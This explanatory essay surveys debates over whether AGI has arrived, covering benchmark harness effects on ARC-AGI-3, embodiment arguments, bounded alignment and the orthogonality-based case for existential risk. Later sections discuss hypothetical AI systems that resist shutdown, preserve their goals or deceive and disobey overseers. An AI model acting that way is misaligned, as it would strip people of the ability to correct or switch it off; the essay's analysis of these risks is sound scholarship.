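They think critics wrongly impose four requirements on general intelligence. It doesn't have to be perfect, because people make mistakes even in their own specialities. It doesn't have to master every task, because no person does. It doesn't have to work as a human brain does, since the brain may be only one of several possible designs. And it doesn't have to be superintelligent, because people aren't.

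Johnson explains that Chen and colleagues' evidence comes in three tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. In a study from March 2025, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the real people for human. The middle tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which almost no one achieves, so it can't be a requirement for general intelligence. Chen and colleagues think the best models have reached the first two tiers.

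Researchers who think AGI has arrived answer objections by pointing to a person or an imagined being with the same limitation. They compare models' confident falsehoods to people's false memories. Models need far more examples than a child does, but these researchers reply that someone who took ten years to become a chess master plays as well as someone who took one. Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Models usually wait for a user to give them a task, but so would an oracle that answered every question correctly.

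Each comparison shows at most that one limitation is compatible with general intelligence. A system with all of them at once might still not be generally intelligent. Will Conner makes a related point in the comments on Daily Nous, noting that Hawking had a body and pursued his own goals. The chess example also relies on treating intelligence as the skill someone ends up with, whereas Chollet defines it by how efficiently they acquire the skill.

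### What the critics say is missing

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the psychologist Gary Marcus replied in *Nature* and published a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they say current models lack persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning and become unreliable when conditions change slightly. They think that companies can train models to do well on benchmarks, and that Chen and colleagues have weakened the original meaning of AGI, which required flexibility in new situations.

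They also object to judging intelligence by behaviour, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them. The birds succeeded even with new photographs, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly about people. In a more recent experiment, language models often agreed with human judges about which news sources were reliable. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, the people often withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident answers.

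This is good evidence that the models were worse at handling uncertainty. But the researchers found this by observing behaviour, so it is a reason to improve behavioural tests rather than abandon them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an example of the original standard, but under that definition only results count and the environment sets the goal. The definition therefore does not support requiring a machine to form its own goals or work in a particular way.

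The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, gives a stronger argument against relying on behaviour. A giant look-up table, which could score highly on universal intelligence, could also hold a reply to every possible typed conversation, but nobody would call it intelligent. He accepts that we infer other people's intelligence from what they do, but says we also know that they have human brains and aren't cheating. We don't have this background knowledge about a machine, so the same behaviour is weaker evidence.

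Maudlin is right that behaviour alone can't prove intelligence. But a complete table of answers would be larger than the visible universe, so a real model must produce its answers in some more compact way, which might involve general-purpose processes. He replies that language models show an unintelligent system can give good answers without being so large. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

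In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the known mechanism of text generation is enough to explain language models' behaviour, so there is no need to infer intelligence. But a complete explanation of how neurons produce human behaviour wouldn't show that people are unintelligent. Researchers also know much less about the mechanism than Vannacci implies. They know how a model is trained and that it produces text piece by piece, but Bergen, one of the *Nature* authors, says they lack a detailed account of how its abilities emerged.

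Other critics object to the wording. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Daniel Story notes on Daily Nous that they define AGI by the tasks people can do, then accuse critics who mention bodily tasks of being biased towards humans. Chen and colleagues could answer that moving a body isn't a cognitive task, but they would then have to say which tasks are.

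LeCun says that even people don't have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues set this view aside as too disconnected from most discussion of AI, so they conclude only that if individual people have general intelligence, current models do too. LeCun would reject this conclusion too, since he doesn't think language models are a path to human-level intelligence.

### One model, two scores

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which did very well on a test of the flexibility that critics said was missing. The test, ARC-AGI-3, comes from Chollet's ARC Prize organisation and consists of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another.

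The difference came from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer, which for Astra preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its extra reasoning switched off, far above its best score on the Standard harness. Much of its difficulty on the Standard harness therefore seems to have been in keeping track of what it had already worked out.

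OpenAI had complained about this five weeks before Astra's launch. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, finished all six levels with OpenAI's own harness. The developers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, later claimed 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, against an official score of 30.16%, but the higher figure is the vendor's own.

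Some news coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own reports did this and says the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

Each harness has its advantages. Human players remember their earlier moves without choosing which notes to keep, and the adapter comes closer to this. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, because it gives every model the same interface. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games using that harness.

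ARC Prize had expected AI to need more moves than people even when it solved a game. To set a human baseline, it tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who completed each level. With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. These figures count only moves made in the game, not what Astra learned in training or how much it calculated between moves.

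ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not call Astra an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and ARC Prize had said in advance that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was less cautious. He said at the launch that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). When someone asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler thinks it has become a marketing term.

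OpenAI has since made larger claims. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that in December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. This is a prediction, so it isn't evidence that AGI has already arrived.

### Four verdicts on Astra

The verdict on Astra depends on the definition:

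| Definition | What it requires | Is Astra an AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | High autonomy, and outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Not shown |
| Human test battery (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Full marks in ten domains of human ability | Probably not |
| Skill acquisition (ARC Prize) | Learning any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | Not shown, despite strong evidence in one kind of game |
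| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | No pass mark, only a score | No verdict possible |

The economic definition is demanding because the charter doesn't exclude physical work. Suppose physical work makes up 40% of the value of all work, and Astra can do none of it. Astra would then have to outperform people at more than five-sixths of the remaining work, measured by value, to reach "most". At the launch, OpenAI said that customers could delegate tasks to Astra with more confidence, which is a much smaller claim. Chen and colleagues would reject the economic definition anyway, because they regard profitability as a possible result of general intelligence, not a part of it.

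Whether Astra passes the human battery is less certain, because the newest model Hendrycks and colleagues had scored by August 2026 was GPT-5, which got zero for storing new memories. Astra's high score in the games depended on keeping a record of its earlier reasoning, which they would probably treat as a workaround. Astra fails the battery unless it can also retain what it learns from one week to the next.

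ARC-AGI-3 provides direct evidence about skill acquisition, but the phrase "any skill a human can" also covers running a school and repairing a boiler. Mike Knoop, a cofounder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as TNW reports.

Universal intelligence does not settle whether AGI has arrived. Someone could set the threshold at an average person's score, but nobody can calculate that score or Astra's, and both would depend on the choice of reference machine.

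### Facts and definitions

We can separate the two kinds of disagreement by asking which disputes would end if everyone had a complete record of what a system would do in every situation. The record would settle how often models fail when conditions change slightly, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues say they do. Astra's results have already weakened the claim that models can't handle unfamiliar problems, at least in closed games.

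More testing can't settle the dispute about autonomy, because both sides already accept the same facts. Chen and colleagues agree with Conner that current models rarely start anything without a user, but Conner thinks general intelligence may require forming new goals, and they think it doesn't. A complete record of a model's behaviour wouldn't answer Maudlin's objection either, but facts about the model's internal processes could help.

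The philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the idea of an *essentially contested concept* in 1956 to explain why some arguments of this sort never end. Such a concept has several parts, people use it to praise as well as describe, and competent speakers disagree about which parts matter most. Democracy is a common example. Two people might agree on the facts of every election and court ruling in a country and still disagree about whether it is a democracy, because one cares more about majority rule and the other about minority rights.

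Aguilera Briones thinks "general intelligence" has several of these features and predicts that better machines will not end the argument. This has held up so far, because Astra's scores changed opinions about what AI can do without producing agreement that Astra is AGI. Gallie also required the rival parties to recognise a shared example, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether they do. LeCun's position suggests that they don't, since nearly everyone else starts from humans as the example and he rejects it.

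In June 2026 Aguilera Briones proposed a framework for judging definitions of AGI by how well they could settle public claims. It rates each definition low, partial or high on five criteria:

- whether competent people could agree on the result of a test
- whether the definition fixes the range of tasks before anyone tests a system
- whether it states if autonomy is required
- whether it specifies the standard or comparison group
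- whether results stay comparable when the test changes

A separate audit records who wrote each definition, who benefits if a system meets it, who certifies the result, whether anyone can appeal and who may change the rules. It gives no total score. The human battery and Chollet's approach each rated high on three of the five criteria, and OpenAI's charter rated partial on all five. The claim that a system is AGI because it outperforms people on many tasks rated low on four, mainly because whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks.

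The high rating for the breadth of Chollet's approach is generous, because ARC Prize itself describes ARC-AGI-3 as tightly bounded. But the criteria are useful. ARC Prize, for instance, decided to publish results from both harnesses with clear labels. If it had replaced the Standard harness, nobody could have compared Astra fairly with Sol. Aguilera Briones accepts that other purposes need other criteria. A government that wants early warning of danger might prefer a definition that produces some false alarms.

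### What depends on the verdict

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the terms under which Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. OpenAI's charter defined AGI too vaguely for this purpose. According to documents reported in 2024, the companies had agreed to define AGI as systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors, about $100 billion. A narrow share-trading program could meet that definition, while a system as capable as any person might not if competitors kept its price low.

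In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one. They changed the terms again on 27 April 2026. OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP* states that the payments will continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Willison and The Decoder both conclude that the AGI clause is gone.

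Brockman's remark about the "AGI era" therefore had no effect on the payments. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reported in late October that the April terms still applied. Microsoft had received $10 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the quarter ending 30 September, though it did not disclose how much was shared revenue and how much was for cloud services.

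OpenAI's proposals for safety rules don't depend on whether AGI has arrived either. In an essay of 30 November 2026, it suggested that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass successive capability thresholds. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base these thresholds on *perplexity*, which it calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. Perplexity is defined much more exactly than "AGI", but companies' figures would be comparable only if they measured it on the same text. It also doesn't measure whether people can still monitor a model, which OpenAI wants to be the main concern at the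 first threshold.

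## Can general intelligence be separated from a living body with needs?

Chen and colleagues' critic Will Conner suggested that general intelligence may require forming new goals. A more radical view is that only something with needs can have goals of its own, so a machine would have to become much like a living thing before it could be generally intelligent. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, argues for this in five steps:

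1. People formed the concept of intelligence by comparing one another and then extended it to other animals, so its meaning comes from living things.
2. A living thing acts on its own behalf, above all to stay alive.
3. Its autonomy and general ability come from that condition.
4. So a machine with the same autonomy and generality would have purposes of its own.
5. A machine without purposes of its own is only a tool, and its intelligence is really that of its designers.

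Bruiger is tentative about the third step, writing only that some kind of selection may turn out to be the only way to get the autonomy and generality that people want. If the argument works, anyone who wants AGI faces a dilemma, because they want a machine with the flexibility of an agent, able to handle any task without supervision, and the obedience of a tool. Bruiger says that a system that could carry out any goal but had none of its own "may prove to be a contradiction in terms". He compares the hope for such a system to slavery, since even a devoted slave wants to live. He advises building powerful tools and keeping them under human control.

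### What autopoiesis adds

Bruiger takes his account of living things from Maturana and Varela's *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980). *Autopoiesis* means self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes its own components, which keep the network going and separate it from its surroundings. A bacterium, for instance, makes the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemistry that makes them. A car factory is *allopoietic* because it produces something other than itself.

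According to Bruiger, things matter to an organism because it will die if it fails to maintain itself. A hungry rat values the food it gets for pressing a lever, but the "reward" that developers use to train a program means nothing to the program. Giving the program a robot body wouldn't change this unless the robot also depended on its surroundings for its existence.

Maturana and Varela's own theory gives little support to the claim that living things have purposes. They describe living systems as machines and hold that a machine's purpose belongs to an observer's description of it. In *Biology of Cognition* (1970), Maturana states that "a living system is not a goal-directed system". He compares it to a pilot who flies on instruments alone. The pilot is puzzled when his friends congratulate him on a perfect landing in the dark, because he only kept the readings within certain limits. On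 this view, neither a bacterium nor a guided missile has a purpose of its own.

Later writers therefore added a further condition. Thompson (2012) agrees that bacteria swim towards sugar because it is food for them, but says self-production alone doesn't explain this. The bacteria also need what Di Paolo, in *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency*, calls adaptivity, the ability to regulate themselves according to whether conditions are getting better or worse for their survival. Bruiger can accept this, since he already defines an organism as an adaptive autopoietic system.

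Simple self-regulation is much easier to build than a metabolism. Many robot vacuum cleaners return to their charging docks when their batteries run low. Bruiger would not count one as an agent, because it doesn't produce its own parts, and he suspects that the parts might also have to repair and reorganise themselves, as cells do. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) leaves open whether self-maintenance in a machine would concern its battery, its hardware or its learned skills. Recharging itself does not make a vacuum cleaner any better at solving unfamiliar problems.

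### Does generality need self-maintenance?

Self-maintenance isn't sufficient for general intelligence, even on Bruiger's account. Every organism maintains itself, but most have a narrow range of abilities. An oak can live for centuries without learning to do anything new. Bruiger says that every species is smart enough for its niche, and that inflexible instincts are no less intelligent if they serve the organism. He follows Burkart and colleagues in attributing the greater generality of some species to changing environments.

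All the generally intelligent things we knew of before AI were alive, but this is poor evidence that general intelligence depends on being alive. Evolution can only produce things that survive and reproduce, so it would have given us living examples either way. Being alive could still be necessary for general intelligence.

A better argument is that needs determine what is relevant. Any new situation resembles past ones in countless ways, and an animal has to pick out the resemblances that matter. Rafiee and Sutton explain that an agent's goals and needs determine which ones those are. Bruiger similarly asks how a machine could decide how to divide up the world, if not by its own preferences. This is a good reason to think a general intelligence needs *some* goal. But an assigned goal can also determine what is relevant. For example, a plumber looking for a leak in someone else's house ignores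 the colour of the wallpaper.

### Birds and aircraft

Flight is the usual example of separating an ability from the living things that first had it. Birds and aircraft rely on the same aerodynamics, but aircraft don't eat, grow or reproduce. Someone who had seen only birds and insects fly might have thought that flight required a metabolism.

Bruiger replies that birds and aircraft also share the intent to move freely in three dimensions and get from one place to another. This is a creature's motive, and people built aircraft because they have it too. In that sense, he thinks, both flight and intelligence are grounded in biological needs.

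This reply doesn't support his argument, because the passengers, not the aircraft, want to get to Lisbon. Similarly, people might build an intelligent machine only because they need something from it, and the machine could still have no needs.

Bruiger argues more convincingly that a single word can hide important differences. A baseball pitcher and a pitching machine both "pitch", but the machine can't notice that the batter is tired and change its plan. "Thinking" may hide similar differences between brains and computers. The only way to find out is to check which abilities the machine lacks. An aircraft, for example, can't heal a damaged wing but can still cross an ocean.

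### Do current AI agents count against him?

An *AI agent*, in the industry's sense, is a program that carries out a task in many steps, usually by combining a language model with tools such as a web browser. To fix a fault in a large program, for example, an agent can search the files, form a hypothesis about the cause, change the code, test it and try something else if the test fails. GPT-6 Astra worked out the aims of unfamiliar games without instructions. None of these systems has a metabolism, so they are evidence that flexible work towards a distant goal doesn't require one. The strength of this evidence depends on how general the systems are, which researchers dispute.

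Bruiger could reply that a guided missile also seeks a goal, but that the goal belongs to the people who launched it. Rafiee and Sutton support part of this reply. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, and it can use them to evaluate a whole course of action, including delayed effects. But the designers still decide what earns a reward. Some programs generate their own rewards, for example when they get better at predicting their surroundings. Rafiee and Sutton think these programs come closer to having their own standards of success but fall short of an organism's autonomy.

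The reply is right that the goals come from the designers, but it doesn't show that the intelligence does too. A program can get its goal from people and still have skills that none of them has. AlphaGo's designers chose the goal of winning at Go, but they couldn't have found its moves themselves.

The reply also makes Bruiger's conclusion less interesting. If nothing without needs can count as autonomous, however much it can do unsupervised, then autonomous machines must have needs by definition, and we learn nothing about what machines without needs can do. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese argues that AI should take the organic roots of agency seriously, but accepts that their absence might not matter for engineering. Their absence matters more to researchers who want accurate models of natural minds.

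The dilemma therefore depends on two meanings of "autonomy". A machine may be autonomous because it works without supervision or because it has purposes of its own. People who want AGI to do their work are asking for the first, and Bruiger hasn't shown that a machine with the first kind of autonomy must also have the second. The orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, implies that it need not. Bruiger's comparison with slavery doesn't support his argument, because slaves already wanted to live before anyone gave them orders.

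### Uses that nobody has listed

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, also start from autopoiesis but add a premise about computation. They argue that nobody can build a generally intelligent machine using ordinary algorithms, whereas Bruiger worries that such a machine would be hard to control.

Roli and colleagues base their argument on *affordances*, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings offer to an agent. An engine block belongs in a car, but it can also serve as a paperweight, a tractor chassis or a tool for cracking coconuts. They say that nobody could list all its possible uses in advance, or deduce one use, such as cracking coconuts, from another, such as holding down paper. They add that an algorithm can only make deductions from categories its designers have given it, explicitly or implicitly. They conclude that an algorithm, unlike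 a crow or a person, can't discover a truly new use and so can't have general intelligence.

The premise about lists is plausible, but an algorithm doesn't need a list of uses. It could start from an object's shape, weight and hardness, and predict what would happen if a coconut hit one of its corners. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could find the use if it had the information that engine blocks have hard, sharp corners and that coconuts break on such things. They say this wouldn't be a real discovery, because the answer was already implicit in that information. By that standard, a person who worked it out from the same facts wouldn't have discovered anything either.

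A fixed set of building blocks is also less restrictive than they suggest. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³, strings of 100 characters. These include a short description of nearly any use anyone will ever find for an engine block, so the difficulty is in picking out the useful strings.

Roli and colleagues discuss this difficulty. If a robot has to combine several steps before the coconut opens, it may get no sign of progress along the way and might succeed only by luck. This is a real problem for robots, but a crow faces it too. To show that algorithms can't solve it, Roli and colleagues would have to identify something the crow does that no algorithm could copy. They say that organisms create new meanings for themselves, but they don't explain how this would help with the search in a way that a computer couldn't imitate. Antikythera's *Survival* takes the opposite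 view, that life is "inherently computational" and that an organism needs the equivalent of a universal computer to construct itself.

Their added premise also depends on an older one. They say the root of the limitation is that algorithms can't want anything, which is close to Bruiger's view. They could dismiss Astra's success on similar grounds, since the games' designers had fixed the rules and aims. But Astra wasn't told the rules or aims, so its success is at least some evidence that an algorithm can find out what unfamiliar objects are good for.

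### What follows for alignment?

Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, accepts that a general intelligence might exist only as software, but still models it on living agents. He defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment productively and creatively, "on its own behalf", in almost every situation it meets. By this definition, a rat that thrives in a city might qualify, but a machine that cured diseases and designed bridges only because people asked it to would not.

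He concludes that powerful AGI agents can't be perfectly aligned or almost completely controlled, even in principle. The most we can hope for is *bounded alignment*, in which an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. People already accept this standard for well-behaved humans and trained animals.

Only a small part of this conclusion follows from the definition. If general intelligence means acting on one's own behalf, then a perfectly obedient machine with no interests isn't generally intelligent. But the definition doesn't imply that such a machine would be less useful, or that an agent with its own interests must come into conflict with people. Roli and colleagues make a similar unsupported inference when they say that an AGI that chose its own goals would "by definition" not be aligned with our interests. A nurse can freely choose to look after patients,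 and that goal is still aligned with the patients' interests.

Minai also argues that usefulness creates risk. He thinks even a robot waiter would need creativity, imagination and the motivation to pursue goals it generated itself, because no one could give it instructions for every situation. He is right that it would have to form subgoals, such as finding a mop after a customer spills soup, but it could form these to serve the customers, without ambitions of its own. He adds that a creative agent would be able to deceive and disobey. A creative person would be too, which only shows that safety depends on what the agent is disposed to do.

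His other reasons are better, and they don't depend on his definition:

- **Human values are vague and conflict.** If one neighbour wants a tree for its shade and the other wants it cut down for the light, no machine can satisfy both.
- **Nobody can specify a goal so completely that it rules out every harmful way of achieving it.**
- **The world is unpredictable.** Suppose a machine behaves acceptably in 99.99% of its decisions, and its mistakes are independent of one another. Over 10,000 decisions, it would have a 63% chance of making at least one unacceptable one.
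- **A machine that keeps learning may lose the values it started with.**

All of these problems could arise in a machine that had no needs and never acted on its own behalf. They make perfect alignment unrealistic for powerful tools too, so building tools, as Bruiger advises, would avoid a conflict of interests but not these problems.

Minai, by contrast, recommends making AGI agents more like animals, including in their drives, so that people can understand and train them more easily. He would also teach the agents values in stages from the beginning, as children learn them, instead of correcting a finished model. Familiar drives might well make a machine's behaviour easier to predict, but he places self-preservation at the root of those drives, so copying them would also give the machine a reason to resist being switched off.

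## Do the arguments that advanced AI is dangerous depend on general intelligence?

A machine might have a reason to resist shutdown even without an animal's drives, because it can't finish its task once it is off. This idea is part of the argument that advanced AI poses an *existential risk*, a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. The argument is usually about machines more intelligent than people, so a confused concept of general intelligence could undermine it.

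Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and it would be beyond their control (the *singularity claim*).
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the *orthogonality thesis*).
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

In his orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares intelligence and goals to two axes at right angles, where an agent's position on one doesn't fix its position on the other. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines highly intelligent machines that want only to count grains of sand, calculate digits of pi or make as many paperclips as possible. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system might have no room for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted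 to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

### The charge of equivocation

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. They think the singularity claim is about *general intelligence*, because writers on superintelligence start from the human mind and imagine a more capable version of it. In his 2014 book, for instance, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually all domains of interest. The orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental intelligence*, skill at finding means to a goal, whatever the goal is. If they are right, the argument equivocates between the two.

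They try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, they find the orthogonality thesis implausible, because people can reflect on their goals, decide which matter more and change them for ethical reasons. Even someone brought up to care only about paperclips could come to see this as a mistake. A machine that greatly outperformed people at almost everything should be able to do the same.

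If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt the singularity claim. AlphaGo is already superhuman at finding means to a given goal, but it isn't dangerous because it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to recognise that it needs electricity, that people control the supply and that it could stop them from cutting the supply. They describe this as moving to a wider *frame*. A general has to keep redefining the problem, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war, while a foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order.

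They think a machine that can widen the frame this far is no longer merely instrumental. If it can realise that it can't win at Go while switched off, they see no reason why it couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Müller and Cannon consider two extra assumptions that might rescue the argument. The first is relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other, so reflecting on goals could not reveal a better one. They object that people who warn about AI have neither stated nor defended this assumption. The second is that a machine might know what is right but have no motive to do it. They reply that this may be impossible, and that a machine with no motivation at all might not be dangerous.

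### Does a broad mind have to judge its goals?

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months, arguing in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, so he regards all intelligence as instrumental.

He doesn't need such a strong claim, because intelligence can be both general and instrumental in Müller and Cannon's terms. "General" means not narrow, and "instrumental" contrasts with an ability to judge goals. Legg and Hutter's definition, which Müller and Cannon use as an example of instrumental intelligence, requires success in a wide range of environments. AlphaGo is harmless because it is narrow, but a program that also understood electricity, banks and people could use all of that knowledge to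 win at Go.

Cannon invited criticism of the paper on LessWrong, in a post called *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk). One commenter offered as a counterexample a version of AIXI, the idealised agent from the theory of universal intelligence. It can succeed in a huge range of environments, but nothing in its design lets it revise what counts as a reward. Another commenter objected that AIXI can't reason about its goals at all. That is true, but it supports the counterexample, because it means an agent can have great breadth without being able to judge goals. No real computer could run AIXI, so the example shows only that the idea of such an agent is coherent.

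Häggström also denies that it is arbitrary which thoughts a machine could have. He says a superintelligent Go player could consider any thought that people can, but wouldn't accept false ones, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. He claims that "killing all humans has negative utility" would also be false for this machine, because by "negative utility" it would mean winning fewer games.

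This answer is too easy. Müller and Cannon explained on LessWrong that they meant utility in Jeremy Bentham's sense, as pleasure and the absence of pain. A superintelligent machine could work out that killing everyone would destroy a great deal of pleasure. Häggström's better answer is that the machine could know this and not care. A historian can know exactly what a medieval monk had to do each day without feeling obliged to do it. Such a machine is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, which is about an agent's goals, not its beliefs about ethics.

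Häggström therefore has the stronger case on equivocation. The argument can use "intelligence" to mean the same thing throughout: skill at achieving goals in a wide range of situations. But Müller and Cannon could still be right that an agent with this skill would tend to give up bad goals.

### Would a general agent revise its goals?

Häggström thinks a superintelligent machine would rarely change its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake. For example, a machine whose final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips might consider switching to preserving ecosystems. It could only judge the switch by its current goal, so it would choose whichever option led to more paperclips. Usually that means keeping the goal it has. Bostrom calls this tendency *goal-content integrity*.

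In exceptional cases, an agent may have reason to change its goals. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip-maximizing machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The machine agrees because that leads to more paperclips. Bostrom adds that an agent might change its goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain, or because part of a complicated goal took too many resources to store.

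Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, use cases like these to distinguish two versions of the thesis. The cases refute the strong version, that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, but not the weak version, that each pairing is possible in some environment. They don't help Müller and Cannon much, because in most of them the machine gives up its old goal because doing so serves that goal, not because it has found a better one.

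Häggström's reasoning assumes that the machine has a fixed final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligent machine couldn't see that something else was more worthwhile than making paperclips. Häggström answered that the final goal of such a machine would never have been simply to make paperclips, but to make them until it found something better. He later admitted that this answer was somewhat circular. It makes final goals stable by definition and leaves open whether real machines will have any.

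Some commenters on LessWrong made a similar argument about people. Someone who wants chocolate, reads how much fat it contains and decides against it has changed an intermediate goal, while a deeper wish to be thin stays the same. This describes the chocolate case well, but one could explain away any change of goal by supposing a deeper, hidden goal. Bostrom himself thinks people sometimes willingly change their final goals. His example is someone who decides to have a child, expecting to value the child for its own sake, though they don't particularly like children yet.

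Müller and Cannon have the stronger argument on this step. A general agent might revise its goals, and goal integrity rules this out only for agents of a particular design.

But a revised goal may be no safer than the old one. In an example from the LessWrong discussion, a Chinese nationalist and an American nationalist might both become more intelligent without either changing sides. Human history is the best evidence here, because Müller and Cannon take people as their model of general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, yet some have planned genocides and carried them out over many years. The argument for existential risk requires only that some dangerous goals might survive reflection.

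According to Häggström, reflection would guarantee good behaviour only if three claims were true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. Häggström doubts that they are all true but accepts that his reasoning about goals would mostly fail if they were. He points out that uncertainty about them lowers the risk without removing it. If there were a 20% chance that all three were true, and if that guaranteed our safety, a 10% risk would fall only to 8%.

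Even then, a machine that followed objective morality might harm us. If only pleasure mattered, it might have a duty to replace people with matter that produces pleasure more efficiently. Bostrom discussed this possibility in his 2014 book.

*Against Coercion* (2026) claims more confidently that if there are objective moral truths (moral realism) and an AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will adopt the objective values whatever its designers want. But it also says that agents can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, and that this is why we blame people for breaking them. An AI that recognised a moral law could presumably break it too.

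*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to the orthogonality thesis for a different reason. It argues that intelligence and values evolved together, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. The paper concludes that a superintelligent paperclip maker is highly unrealistic, since the idea assumes that intelligence and values are completely separate. This is a fair warning against treating intelligence as a finished component that can be given any goal. But values that evolved along with intelligence needn't be kind. An owl's excellent hearing, for example, evolved along with its taste for mice and helps it kill them.

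### How Bostrom leaves the structure of abilities open

Bostrom avoids much of this dispute by defining "intelligence" as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. He accepts that a fully *rational* agent might have to understand moral facts and act on them. But an agent could lack the faculty this requires and still be excellent at planning, and he wants to know what such an agent would do. He adds that a superintelligent agent needn't be fully rational in every domain, even about means.

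Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence likewise requires high performance without specifying what produces it. Either one general mechanism or thousands of specialised ones working together would satisfy it. Doubts about whether g reflects a single ability in the human brain therefore don't affect his argument.

Another doubt about general intelligence also applies to the definition of superintelligence. The phrase "virtually all domains of interest" describes breadth without specifying a distribution of tasks, so it is unclear whether a machine that was hopeless at comforting the bereaved would count. This gap in the definition matters less to the argument about risk, because a machine could be dangerous without that skill.

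A greater limitation is that the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that dangerous goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers for defending the modest claim about possibility and then relying on a stronger one, which makes hostile AI seem more probable than the evidence warrants. The criticism is fair against anyone who treats the standard argument's two premises as sufficient. Estimating the risk also requires evidence about how developers train AI systems and which goals the systems acquire as a result.

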